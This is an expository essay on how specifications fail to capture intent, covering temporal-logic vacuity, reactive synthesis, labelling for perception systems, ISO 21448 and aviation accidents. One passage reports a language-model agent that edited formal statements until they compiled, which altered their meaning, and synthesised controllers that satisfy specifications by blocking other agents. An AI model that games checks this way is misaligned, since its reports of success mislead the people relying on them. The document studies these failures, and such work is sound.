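If the text of a specification is incomplete, studying the machine can't reveal what it was meant to do, for a reason the philosopher Saul Kripke gave in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He invents a function called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. A calculator that has only handled smaller numbers has behaved exactly as a quus machine would. If it now shows 5 for 68 + 57, it may be a faulty adding machine or a working quus machine.

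Further testing doesn't remove the difficulty, because any physical machine will handle only finitely many numbers before it wears out. Asking what the machine would do if it were working properly doesn't help either, because "properly" assumes we already know which function it is supposed to compute. Kripke concludes that whether a machine malfunctions depends on the program its designer had in mind, not on the physical object alone. The patrol robot raises the same problem. It challenges the guard again and again, which is just what a robot would do if its buyer wanted to keep the guard awake. Someone with the robot and its complete logs, but no documents or witnesses, could not tell whether the buyer wanted this behavior.

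This supports Dijkstra and Turner in one respect, since it shows that "correct" needs a standard outside the machine. But a specification is also finite text, and Kripke raises the same doubt about words and about a person's own past thoughts. In his reading of Wittgenstein, people can speak of right and wrong uses of a word because a community broadly agrees on how to use it and corrects those who use it differently. Judging whether a program conforms to its specification therefore also relies on a shared understanding that the text doesn't contain. Engineers agree far more closely about "plus" than about "an appropriate distance", which is a good reason to prefer precise specifications. It doesn't justify ruling out intent just because nobody wrote it down.

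Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero's *Miscomputation* (2013) classifies the errors that can occur in computing systems and allows intent to count as a standard of correctness. It describes a system at several levels, from what people want of it, through the specification, the algorithm and the code, to physical execution. Errors can enter at each level, as when a chip breaks or a specification omits a function people wanted. On this account, a machine can miscompute even when it executes its code perfectly and the code meets the specification.

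In *On Malfunctioning Software* (2015), they and Luciano Floridi went on to ask whether software can malfunction at all. A kettle with a burnt-out element *dysfunctions*, because it can no longer do what kettles of that model do. A program, considered as the design that all its copies share, cannot fall short in this way, because it doesn't wear out, and if every copy does the wrong thing, the design makes them do it. Floridi and his co-authors accept only that software may *misfunction* in a limited sense, by doing what it is supposed to do but also having unintended and undesirable effects. The robot's treatment of the guard is a fair example. Their argument blames designers for bad software, but it still relies on intent, because nobody can call an effect unintended without some idea of what people intended.

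### When nobody had considered the case

The most difficult objection concerns situations nobody foresaw. Thompson's *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* describes a billing program designed to subtract the units a customer has paid for from the units used and send a bill for the rest. A customer who has used nothing more gets a bill for £0.00. If the designers never thought about such a customer, they had no view about what to send her, so it is unclear how the bill could violate their intent. A sceptic may suspect that "this isn't what we meant" is just a complaint people make after seeing the result.

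The objection is right only about some cases. An imaginary library robot has one rule: every evening, return each book left on a table to its shelf.

The library rents out six desks, where readers leave their books overnight. The head librarian expects the books to stay there, and her human staff have always known this, but she doesn't think to tell the robot's supplier. On its first evening the robot clears all six desks. The intent existed before the error, and the rental agreements and the staff's past practice are evidence of it. The case was foreseen, but nobody wrote it into the rules. This is a semantic failure in the full sense, although the supplier never shared the intent. Smith asks "whose intent matters?" and imagines a chain that begins with a people who want peace and ends with a technician who has to tell two volts from four. Anyone who claims a semantic failure should therefore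 say whose intent the rules missed, which in this case was the librarian's.

Now suppose that a pipe bursts above one of the bookcases, and the robot keeps putting books under the dripping water. Nobody had thought about burst pipes, but if asked separately, the librarian, the supplier and the readers would surely all say that the robot should have left the books on the tables. They wouldn't need a new aim to say so, because they already wanted the books to stay readable. The bill for £0.00 is probably a case of this kind.

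The claim of semantic failure is weaker when nobody had considered the situation beforehand, because it depends on a prediction of what people would have said, which hindsight can easily distort. A fairer test would be to describe the situation to people who don't know how it turned out, ask what the machine should do, and see whether their answers agree. If they do, it is reasonable to say that the rules failed to express what these people wanted, even though none of them had thought about the situation before.

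In the last case, a visitor leaves a book of war photographs on a table in the children's room. The catalogue lists it as a children's book, so the robot puts it on a low shelf there. Some members of the library's board are appalled. Others think a robot shouldn't overrule the catalogue. They had never discussed the question, and they still disagree once they have all the facts. The board had no shared intent for the robot to miss, so anyone who calls this a semantic failure is taking a side in the argument. The board can adopt a rule for the future, and someone might fairly criticise it for not doing so earlier, but the new rule doesn't show that the robot misread an earlier intent. A court deciding such a case might apply a legal test instead of looking for an intent that never existed.

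Even then, an engineer can check whether the robot followed its rule and whether it correctly recognised the book. But recognition can also depend on intent. If the photographs had been in a ring binder, the board might also have disagreed about whether the binder was a book, and there would be no settled answer to whether the robot had recognised it correctly.

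## Formal specifications that are satisfied without doing what was wanted

Words such as "person" and "patrol" can be interpreted differently, so engineers of safety-critical systems sometimes write their specifications in formal logic. A logical formula has one exact meaning, and software can check a design against it. But a machine can satisfy a formula for a reason the formula's author never thought of, and then the design passes the check even though the machine doesn't do what anyone wanted.

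### "Always" and "eventually"

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Always P" means that P holds at every moment from now on. "Eventually P" means that P holds at some moment, now or later. Engineers typically use "always" to rule out something bad, such as a collision, and "eventually" to demand something good, such as reaching a destination. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, describe a very common combination, the response pattern: always, if P happens, Q eventually follows. For a machine that controls access to a shared printer, this could be "always, if a request comes, a grant eventually follows", or in symbols:

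**□(request → ◊grant)**

"Eventually" is a weaker requirement than it seems because it sets no deadline. A machine that grants a request after ten years still satisfies the formula. No one can prove a violation from a finite log either, because the grant may still come. Engineers who need a deadline can use a richer logic whose operators include time limits.

"Eventually" also requires only one occurrence. Sogokon and colleagues formalise a simple surveillance task in which a robot must visit five regions near the windows of a building. Their formula is "eventually the robot is at B, and eventually it is at C", and so on up to F. A robot that visits each region once and then parks permanently satisfies it. Specifying a patrol that continues all night requires "always eventually" for each region.

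A system can also satisfy an "if A, then B" specification without doing what was wanted, because logicians count the statement as true whenever A is false. A system that never receives a request therefore satisfies the printer formula, even if it cannot grant one. Likewise, "always, if the robot detects a person, it eventually asks for a pass" is true of a patrol robot with its camera unplugged. These are cases of *vacuous satisfaction*, in which a formula holds only because part of it is never tested.

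### A test for empty passes

A model checker is a program that checks whether a formula holds in every possible run of a model of a design. If the formula fails in some run, the tool produces that run as a counterexample for an engineer to study. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi note in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that if the formula holds, most tools give no example of how it was satisfied. An engineer who sees only "passed" can't tell a working printer controller from one that never receives a request.

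Ilan Beer and three colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa published a test for this in 1997, in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas*, and Kupferman and Vardi extended it to a wider family of temporal logics. For the printer it works like this:

1. Check the original formula. If it fails, there is an ordinary error to fix and no need to go on.
2. Replace "grant" by "false", which gives "always, if a request comes, something impossible eventually follows".
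3. Check the new formula. Since the impossible never happens, it can hold only if no request ever comes.
4. If the new formula holds, the original pass was vacuous.
5. If the new formula fails, the counterexample is a run in which a request comes. The original formula holds in every run, so in this one a grant must follow. The engineer now has an example of the formula doing some work.

One replacement is enough because the formula is hardest to satisfy when "false" replaces "grant". If the formula still holds, it would hold with anything in that place, so "grant" has no effect on whether it holds. For "request", which is on the "if" side, the hardest replacement is "true". The formula then becomes "always, a grant eventually follows", and if that holds, grants keep coming whether or not there are requests.

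Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20% of formulas pass trivially in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a trivial pass always points to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The 20% figure, which other researchers often repeat, is a summary of one company's experience with hardware, not a count from a stated sample. It applies only to first runs, before engineers have cleaned up their formulas.

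The word "always" in their report now looks too strong. Shoham Ben-David, one of Beer's co-authors, later wrote with others in *Vacuity in practice* that, according to published studies, the people doing the verification don't consider every vacuity they find a problem. Ben-David and Kupferman likewise observe in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some results highly informative and others meaningless. A vacuity could be harmless if, for example, a printer controller simply offers the printer to each user in turn. The controller passes the formula whether or not anyone sends a request, and its engineers may have intended exactly that design.

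A formula can pass the vacuity test and still be the wrong formula. The robot that tours the windows once does visit each of them, so replacing any visit with "false" makes the formula fail, and the test detects no problem. The test only compares a formula with a model, so it has the same limit Smith found in proofs of correctness. That limit also applied when Webster and colleagues, in a project described by Sogokon and colleagues, checked a model of an unmanned aircraft against three short passages from the British Rules of the Air, a document of about 15,000 words. One passage requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right, and the engineers had to translate that English sentence into logic themselves.

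### Controllers that defeat their own assumptions

In the examples so far, an engineer designs the machine and a tool checks it. In *reactive synthesis*, the engineer writes only the specification, and an algorithm builds the controller. The specification usually consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the controller must provide if those assumptions hold. The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move. It searches for a strategy that makes "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold" true in every case, so the resulting controller is correct by construction.

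That "if" is as treacherous here as in the printer formula, because a controller can influence whether the assumptions hold. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare the problem to a football coach who promises to win a match provided none of his players gets injured, and then injures one himself. They also give a small formal example. The controller must grant every request at the next step. The engineer assumes that requests never stop coming for good, and that after each request no other comes until a grant. A controller that never grants anything satisfies this specification:

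1. The first request arrives, and the controller does nothing.
2. If the user sends another request, the user has broken the assumption about waiting for a grant.
3. If the user sends no more requests, the user has broken the assumption that requests keep coming.
4. One assumption is false in either case, so the "if … then" statement is true.

The controller loses this game only if the assumptions hold and the guarantees don't. The algorithm therefore doesn't rank a run in which both hold above a run in which neither does. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) reports that synthesised systems tend to work actively towards violating their assumptions.

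*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a maze of six cells in which a robot can satisfy its specification without doing what was wanted. Walls block the left and right sides, so the only way between the lower and upper rows is through the two middle cells. The robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. A second robot shares the maze, and the engineer assumes that it will keep visiting the other two corners. The obvious solution is for the first robot to wait until the second has gone up and reached its corner, then go up to its own, and for the two to take turns in the same way coming down.

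Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to slugs, an established synthesis tool, which produced a controller that makes the first robot block the second. When the second robot moves up, the first moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot needs that corner, so it can never again do what the engineer assumed it would. If the second robot is slow to set off, the first parks in the middle passage instead, with the same effect. Neither robot does its job, yet the controller meets its specification exactly. The result resembles specification gaming, in which a trained agent scores well on its stated objective in an unwanted way, except that this controller was not trained and is proven to meet its specification.

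One response is to choose better assumptions. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) points out that a system can satisfy its specification vacuously if it can falsify an assumption, and requires that the environment be able to meet the assumption whatever the system does. This requirement would have exposed the problem in the maze, where one robot can always block the other. But it would also have ruled out an assumption that is reasonable for two robots that make way for each other, and Bloem and colleagues call a condition of this kind "rather strong". *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) leaves the decision to the engineer, because in some applications the engineer intends the controller to win by forcing the environment to break an assumption. Its tool displays the positions from which the controller can do so.

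Other remedies change what counts as a good controller. Bloem and colleagues (2014) list four goals:

- be correct;
- don't be lazy, meaning that the controller should provide the guarantees as well as it can even after an assumption has failed;
- never give up when success depends on luck;
- cooperate with the environment so that it can meet the assumptions.

Standard synthesis meets only the goal of correctness, so the controller it produces can be lazy. For example, an air traffic system may be designed on the assumption that it will handle fewer than 100 planes at once. If a 100th plane arrives, the assumption is false, and a lazy controller may stop serving any planes.

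GR(1), a restricted temporal logic that allows fast synthesis, already partly prevents this. The controller may not violate a safety guarantee, such as "a grant at the next step", before the environment has violated a safety assumption. This excludes a controller that never grants anything, since it would violate the guarantee first. But if the engineer relaxes the guarantee to "a grant eventually", that controller is acceptable again, because without a deadline there is no moment at which it violates the guarantee.

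*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* instead ranks controllers by how far they ensure both the assumptions and the guarantees, and builds one of the highest rank the specification allows. Majumdar and colleagues add a single condition, *non-conflictingness*, which requires that at every point in every run the environment still has some way of meeting its assumptions. Parking in a corner forever violates this condition, and their algorithm produces the strategy of taking turns. Even with the extra condition, computing time grows with the square of the number of states, as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

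An engineer could not have obtained the same effect by adding another formula to the GR(1) specification, because such formulas describe what happens along one run, while non-conflictingness concerns what could still happen. Sogokon and colleagues mention the same limit for a robot on a grid, where the most common temporal logic can express "the robot eventually reaches D" but not "it is always possible for the robot to reach D".

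All this helps against controllers that spoil true assumptions, but not if the assumption was false from the start. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) reports a case study of a toy forklift whose specification assumed that the distance sensor would read clear after a turn. The developers inspected the synthesised controller and were satisfied. In the room, the forklift drove into a corner, turned, and stopped because it was now facing another wall. Under a weaker assumption, that turning eventually leads to a clear reading, the forklift turned once and then waited for the obstacle to go away. The developers found an accurate assumption too complicated to express in GR(1). Jackson and Zave's entailment makes this sort of false domain assumption visible, but a synthesis algorithm treats every assumption as true.

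### When a language model writes the specification

Few people can write temporal logic, and many engineers dislike it. Language models can now translate an ordinary sentence into a formula in seconds, but somebody has to check the translation. The tools that read the formula catch syntax errors but can miss errors in meaning. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) warn in *claimcheck* that a proof of a property narrower than the one requested "is worthless but passes every check".

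The clearest measurements come from mathematics, where researchers use language models to translate theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean won't compile a badly formed statement, but it can't check whether a well-formed one is the theorem the user meant. "Every non-empty finite set of whole numbers has a largest member" compiles, and so does the same sentence without "non-empty", which is false. People may discover a mistake that makes a statement false when nobody manages to prove it, but a mistake that makes the theorem too weak is harder to notice because the weaker statement can still be proved.

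*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested eight systems on translating 227 statements from university textbooks in algebra, topology and analysis into formal code. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for having the same meaning as the original. In every system, more translations compiled than the judges accepted. The gap was widest for an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search, draft and try out its code in Lean. Of its translations, 198 compiled (87.2%), but the judges accepted only 131 (57.7%).

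Since language models also make mistakes as judges, Zhang and colleagues had people check the verdicts. Three reviewers, who didn't know the verdicts, read all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges. By majority, they found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. An expert read 70 accepted translations and agreed with the judges on 67. The judges were therefore somewhat too strict, but most of their rejections were correct, and the agent had translated at least 54 of the 227 statements (23.8%) into valid Lean with a different meaning.

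Feedback from the compiler was part of the cause. An agent that edits a statement until the error messages stop can change what the statement means. When Zhang and colleagues switched the agent's tools on and off, feedback from Lean accounted for most of the rise in translations that compiled, but nearly half of that rise consisted of translations that the judges rejected.

These figures describe an older generation of models. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, one-shot translations by GPT-5.2 reached 21%, while those by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached 83%. A review by two language models attributed only 4 of the two newer models' 54 rejections to the translation and most of the rest to the judge. One of the reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5, so it helped assess rejections of its own translations. The finding is still probably broadly right, because the review procedure had agreed well with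 people on 69 earlier cases, and Lean proved that the translations in each of nine pairs were equivalent even though they had received different grades. But the review covered only rejections, so it can't reveal unfaithful translations that the judge accepted.

A model writing a software specification may also see the program, and the program may be wrong, a problem that doesn't arise with theorems. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, used 500 programming-contest problems and 1,403 solutions in C, all originally written by people. Of the solutions, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro a problem and a solution, without saying whether the solution was correct, and asked for a formal specification. A verifier then checked the program against that specification.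 If the program is faulty and the specification is faithful, verification should fail.

A hypothetical program is meant to return the largest number in a list. It starts with 0 as its answer and updates it whenever it finds a larger number, so for the list −3, −5 it returns 0 instead of −3.

| Specification written for the program | Result of verification | Category in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
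| The result is in the list, and no number in the list is larger | Fails | Correct |
| No number in the list is larger than the result | Passes | Weak |
| The result is the largest number in the list, or 0 if all are negative | Passes | Misled |

The weak specification is not vacuous, because it would reject many other faulty programs. The misled one describes this program perfectly, including its error.

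Wang and colleagues judged faithfulness by running each specification on up to 40 test cases and counting how often it accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. They set the thresholds by comparison with human judgments. This method is approximate because a specification may fail on an untested case. They found both weak and misled specifications that let faulty programs pass. More elaborate prompting, in which the model first worked out the conditions from the requirement alone, didn't fully solve the problem. A rival method that reasons about the program in plain language was better at predicting whether programs met their requirements. For correct programs, supplying the requirement as well as the code didn't raise the share of specifications that passed, so a high pass rate on such programs isn't evidence that a model took the requirement into account.

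Tests and language-model judges catch different mistakes. According to *AfterVibe* (2026), the Verus-SpecGym study found that running a specification on examples exposed errors that the judges missed. *AfterVibe* counts a plain-language specification as correct if a model can use it to regenerate code that behaves like the original. That standard is sensible for documenting software that already works, but the misled specification in the table would also be correct under it.

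The original sentence may not give even a careful human judge enough to check a formula against. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* that a mathematical statement takes its meaning partly from the surrounding text and from unstated conventions. Their benchmark of 460 items therefore supplies the context and, where necessary, specifies which interpretation to assume. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. In one dispute, the Lean statement left out a property that its objects had by definition, and the reviewers split two to one over whether the property still counted as stated.

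Sometimes the original sentence is at fault. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 statements because they were false as printed in the textbook or had lost context when copied out. A faithful translation of a false statement is also false, and a system that quietly corrected the textbook would be translating what the author probably meant instead of what the author wrote.

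## How a detector's categories are fixed and how they go wrong

A formula can specify exactly what the patrol robot must do once it detects a person, but engineers still have to connect the word "person" to sensor readings. They can write a numerical definition or train a detector on examples.

Smart and colleagues' simplest case is a robot that looks for red balls. A digital camera gives each pixel three numbers, for the red, green and blue light that reached it, and the engineers must choose a closed set of these values to count as "red". People treat pink as a sort of red, but for the robot, a shade just outside the set is no more red than blue is. If the engineers draw the boundary in the wrong place, the robot will reject red things or accept things that aren't red.

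The other problem, which a better boundary can't solve, is that the camera measures the light reflected by the ball, and that light depends on the lamp as well as the ball's colour. A white ball under a red light can produce the same numbers as a red ball under a white light, so any set that accepts the red ball also accepts the white one. A red ball under a blue light has little red light to reflect and may fall outside the set, as happens to a red shirt in the article. The engineers have assumed white light, often without writing the assumption down. In Jackson and Zave's scheme, the assumption belongs in W, where a buyer could notice it and ask about the lamps in her building.

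Face detectors have a similar weakness. They respond to groups of pixel values that usually occur when a face is in view, but a face on a poster also produces them, and for many detectors so does an outline sketched on a whiteboard. Smart and colleagues imagine a robot that patrols an art museum at night with orders to photograph anyone it meets, and spends much of its time photographing portraits. The failure is syntactic because the museum meant living people. Whether a category is wrong depends on the job as well as the detector, since the same responses would be correct if the museum used the detector to find the portraits in its catalogue.

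### Examples in place of a definition

Nobody can write down the pixel values that make up a face or a person. People recognise a shirt partly because they know that shirts are made of cloth, are about the size of a torso and usually have someone inside them. Smart and colleagues doubt that anyone could encode all such knowledge, because there is too much of it and some of it is inconsistent. For example, an apple-shaped hot air balloon both is and isn't an apple.

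Developers instead collect pictures, have people label them, and run a program that adjusts the detector's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. If the detector mistakes red apples for people in red shirts, they add pictures of apples labelled "not human" and train it again. The detector still has a boundary between "person" and "not person", which some small change in the pixels will cross, but nobody chose that boundary or can read it from the detector's numbers. The detector is reliable only for pictures like those in its training set, and the article acknowledges that "like" has a very complicated definition here.

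Labelled examples take the place of a specification in a trained detector. What the detector counts as a "person" depends on the labelling rules, how labellers apply them, which scenes the developers record, and how the training program weights different mistakes. Each step can leave out part of what people meant by the word.

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, studied how companies write labelling rules for self-driving cars. They interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research organisations, for more than 50 hours in all. The rules could be vague even about whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. If a rule leaves this open, labellers decide for themselves. If it excludes construction workers, training will push the detector to ignore people who work in the road. One quality expert thought that nobody could write unambiguous rules, because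 images are ambiguous. A data scientist said that guidelines can't be concise and also cover every detail.

Even when a rule seems clear, such as marking only the visible parts of an object, labellers may disagree about what it means, and supervisors sometimes change a label because they interpret the rule differently. An interviewee also reported that labellers don't always understand why they are labelling certain things. This probably matters more than it seems, because knowing the purpose would settle doubtful cases. A labeller who knows that the label "pedestrian" will make a car brake has a good reason to include a construction worker. Saeeda and colleagues report that teams halved their manual reviews to save money, and that misclassifications then remained in the unchecked data.

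A companion paper, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), sorts labelling errors into 18 types. Six concern completeness, five accuracy and seven consistency. The errors include calling the same vehicle a van in one picture and a truck in another, and disagreeing about whether a pedestrian on a scooter is relevant. The researchers coded about 1,050 interview passages and dropped any error that came up three times or fewer, so the list shows which errors experts often mention, not how common each one is in real data or how many detection failures it causes. The two papers list the same participants, so they are not independent evidence. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) divides labelling requirements into what to capture and how to do the labelling, and notes that specific mechanisms for writing such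 requirements are still missing.

Even perfect labels can't help with scenes that nobody recorded. One interviewee said that most datasets show sunny conditions, so models struggle in rain or at night. Another pointed out that nobody can write explicit guidelines for unknown scenarios.

The last step is training, which requires a single number, called the *loss*, that measures how badly the detector is doing. In a common version, the loss for a picture that shows a person is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the detector gives that the picture shows one. A confident mistake therefore has a far higher loss than a hesitant one. The program adjusts the detector to make the average loss as small as it can.

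Suppose that, of 1,000 training pictures of people, 990 show someone standing and 10 show someone crouching.

- Detector A gives every standing person a probability of 95% and every crouching person 5%. Its average loss is 0.99 × 0.051 + 0.01 × 2.996, or about 0.081.
- Detector B gives everyone 90%, for an average loss of 0.105.

On these pictures, training will favour A, which would miss every crouching intruder. The developers wanted a robot that finds intruders however they stand, but the loss rewards doing slightly better on the common case. Counting each crouching picture twice would reverse the order, with 0.110 for A and 0.105 for B. But someone would first have to think of crouching people and record which pictures show them, and missing attributes are among the 18 recurring errors.

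### The semantic gap

In all these steps, people know more about what they want than they put into rules, pictures and weights. Burton and colleagues call this the semantic gap and trace its three causes (complex surroundings, a complex system, and the transfer of decisions to machines) through two cases.

No one can fully describe in advance the city streets a self-driving car will face, and those streets will change as people adapt to driverless cars. The car needs several kinds of sensor to make up for one another's weaknesses, and complicated software to combine their readings. Because no driver is ready to take over, the specification must also cover situations where no action is completely safe.

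The second case is AI Clinician, a program that advises intensive care doctors on treating sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection. It uses 48 recorded variables to assign each patient to one of 750 states, then recommends levels of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for the next four hours. The 750 states do the same job as the set of red pixel values. Two patients with the same readings are in the same state, even if they have different histories or a doctor at the bedside would see a difference. Burton and colleagues warn that the program might recommend more fluid for a patient whom any clinician could see was waterlogged, because the records don't capture every movement of fluid.

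All three causes are present here too. New treatments and new bacteria keep changing the field, and doctors disagree about best practice. The program considers only the patient's present state, which is not how doctors think. Doctors formally make the decision, but busy ones may start to accept the program's advice without questioning it.

Machine learning spares engineers from defining "pedestrian" or "patient who needs fluid", but they must still show that the learned behaviour meets the intent. That requires a statement of the intent, and engineers often turn to machine learning because they can't write one.

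Most of the available remedies involve having the car do less of what people wanted. Manufacturers can confine cars to mapped districts or certain weather, use learned components only where other sensors can check them, or keep a human driver in charge. Burton and colleagues expect manufacturers to relax these limits gradually as evidence accumulates, and to keep amending the specification after the cars are in use. They also trace gaps in moral responsibility and legal liability to the same three causes.

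### Two kinds of insufficiency in ISO 21448

A car can be hazardous even when nothing in it has broken. ISO 21448 attributes such hazards to insufficiencies of specification or performance, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) paraphrases as incomplete requirements and technical limitations.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain how either kind of weakness leads to an accident. The weakness may lie dormant until a *triggering condition* activates it. For example, an object detector's weakness may show only in bad weather or with unusual-looking objects. In those conditions, the detector misses a stopped vehicle and the car fails to brake. Failing to brake would harm nobody on an empty road, but here it causes a collision unless someone reacts in time.

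Their examples, and one about motorway signs from *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, show how the standard's division compares with the division into syntactic and semantic failures.

| Weakness | Type in ISO 21448 | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The specified braking is too weak for the situation | Specification | Semantic |
| The specified detection range is too short for the roads the car will use | Specification | Syntactic, because the car fails to detect an obstacle that is there |
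| The detector misses too many obstacles | Performance | Syntactic |
| The specification omits uncommon motorway signs | Specification | Semantic if the rules list the signs to obey, syntactic if the rule is "obey road signs" |

The rows don't match because the standard groups weaknesses by what engineers must improve, while the terms "syntactic" and "semantic" describe what happened on the road.

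A failure to detect construction workers is harder to classify when the labelling rules left them out. If the engineers count those rules as part of the specification, the detector has an insufficiency of specification. If they treat labelling as part of building the detector, its poor detection rate for construction workers is a performance insufficiency. On the road the failure is syntactic, since the car's category "pedestrian" didn't include a pedestrian who was there. But its origin is semantic in a broad sense, because the labellers followed instructions that didn't express what the buyer meant. This affects the repair, since a more powerful detector trained on the same labels would probably just exclude construction workers more consistently. Someone has to rewrite the rules and relabel the pictures.

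ISO 21448 seems to offer less help with this sort of mistake than with a weak sensor. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), it gives general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for insufficiencies of specification. The gap is understandable, because engineers can count missed obstacles against a set of labels but have nothing to count against when the labels lack a category. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) adds the term "output insufficiencies" for vehicle systems that use AI. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025.

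### Human sight as the standard

One way to state a requirement for a detector without defining its category is to compare it with people. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that if a change to a picture doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the machine's either. They turn this into two requirements that a program can check:

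- The machine should be at least as accurate on the changed pictures as on the originals.
- The machine should give a changed picture the same label as the original about as often as it does when the change is tiny. This check needs no correct labels.

Both apply only to changes that people can tolerate. Hu and colleagues set the limit at the point where people's performance drops significantly. They measured each change on a scale from 0, for no visible loss, to 1, by subtracting from 1 a standard score for how much of the original's visual quality survives. They then showed pictures for a fifth of a second to about 2,000 people, who answered "car" or "not car". The pictures had undergone one of eight types of change, such as frost, blur or altered brightness. Each type had 1,000 pairs of original and changed pictures, and five people judged every picture. For frost, the limit was 0.84 for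 accuracy and 0.91 for consistency.

None of the 13 trained models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a model failed unless the data showed that it met the standard. ResNet50, a well-known model, classified about 99.5% of the original pictures correctly, for example, and 99.1% of pictures with added noise. The shortfall was 0.45 percentage points, but the calculated uncertainty was 0.61 points, so the test doesn't show whether ResNet50 met the requirement. Some other shortfalls were much larger. On a collection of small, blurry pictures, one model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

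The requirements are also relative, because they compare a detector's performance before and after a picture is changed. In a worked example from the paper, ResNet50 recognises one car in three both before and after a change in brightness, so it meets the accuracy requirement. A detector that answered "not a car" to every picture would meet both requirements perfectly, just as the printer satisfies its formula if it never receives a request. Engineers can avoid this problem by also requiring a minimum accuracy on the original pictures.

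The human limits hold only for the kind of pictures that people judged. For frost, the accuracy limit was 0.84 on one collection and 0.61 on the blurry one. Hu and colleagues also tested only cars, and they assumed that all strengths of a change were equally likely, although they note that heavy snow matters less in the tropics. Human sight may also be the wrong standard, since the factory may have bought a robot with an infrared camera to find people whom a guard would miss in the dark.

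Within these limits, the method gives engineers something they can measure, which most labelling guides do not. But it tests only whether a machine keeps applying a category that someone else has already chosen when the view gets worse. Two people who both see a construction worker clearly through frost can still disagree about whether to call him a pedestrian.

### What a test set cannot show

Developers usually judge a detector on a test set, which is made up of labelled pictures kept out of training. As with rubrics for language models, a mistake in the labelling rules can affect both what a detector learns and how it is tested. A detector that ignores construction workers can get full marks if the test labels ignore them too. To find the mistake, someone has to check the labels against the pictures with the car's purpose in mind.

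The test pictures must also resemble the conditions of use. Smart and colleagues imagine that the developers of the patrol robot collected all their test data on moonless Friday nights, when few people were about. The detector could score perfectly on that data and still fail on a Monday with a full moon, because moonlight changes the colours in the images. ISO 21448 covers this problem. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the standard sorts situations into four groups, according to whether they are safe and whether they are known. Developers can include known dangers in a test set, but it will contain unknown ones only by luck.

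Even under the right conditions, chance limits what a test can establish. A detector that misses 0.3% of people still has about a 5% chance of finding all 1,000 people in a random sample (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score doesn't rule out that miss rate. The sample may include only a handful of people from a rare group, such as people in wheelchairs, and finding all of them is weak evidence that the detector is reliable for that group.

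Frame-by-frame scores also leave out the order of the mistakes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that a car can make up for one missed frame by braking harder afterwards, but not for a long run of them. Suppose two detectors each miss a stopped vehicle in 10 of 100 frames, one missing every tenth frame and the other missing ten in a row. They have the same score, but at ten frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres during the second detector's gap. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore suggest stating the requirement over time, for instance by limiting the total time the detector may lose an obstacle as the car approaches it.

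Testing AI Clinician on stored data is also difficult because the data record what happened to patients under the treatment their doctors chose. The program generally recommends more vasopressors and less fluid than the patients received, so its developers had to estimate how patients would have fared under its advice. The estimate treats all patients in the same state as equivalent, so it relies on the categories that are in doubt. Burton and colleagues think it would be better in principle to follow the program's advice for some patients and compare them with others who receive standard care. But following bad advice could seriously harm a patient, and doctors may refuse to continue if they think the program's advice is unwise.

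## Accident investigations of aircraft and spacecraft control software

Accident investigations can reveal failures that a test set misses because nobody thought to include them. Investigators start from the accident and work back to the rules, sensor readings and assumptions behind it. Two well-documented cases concern how software determines that a craft has landed. In 1993 an airliner's computers took nine seconds to register that the plane was on the runway, and in 1999 a spacecraft's computer probably registered a landing while the craft was still 40 metres above Mars.

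### Nine seconds at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt, an Airbus A320 with 64 passengers and six crew, approached Warsaw as a cold front crossed the airport. Pilots who had just landed there warned of windshear, an abrupt change in the wind. Lufthansa's manual allowed crews who expected windshear to fly up to 20 knots faster than normal, and this crew added about 20 knots. The tower gave them outdated wind data that suggested a headwind, but the wind had shifted, and they landed with a tailwind of 15 to 18 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 10.

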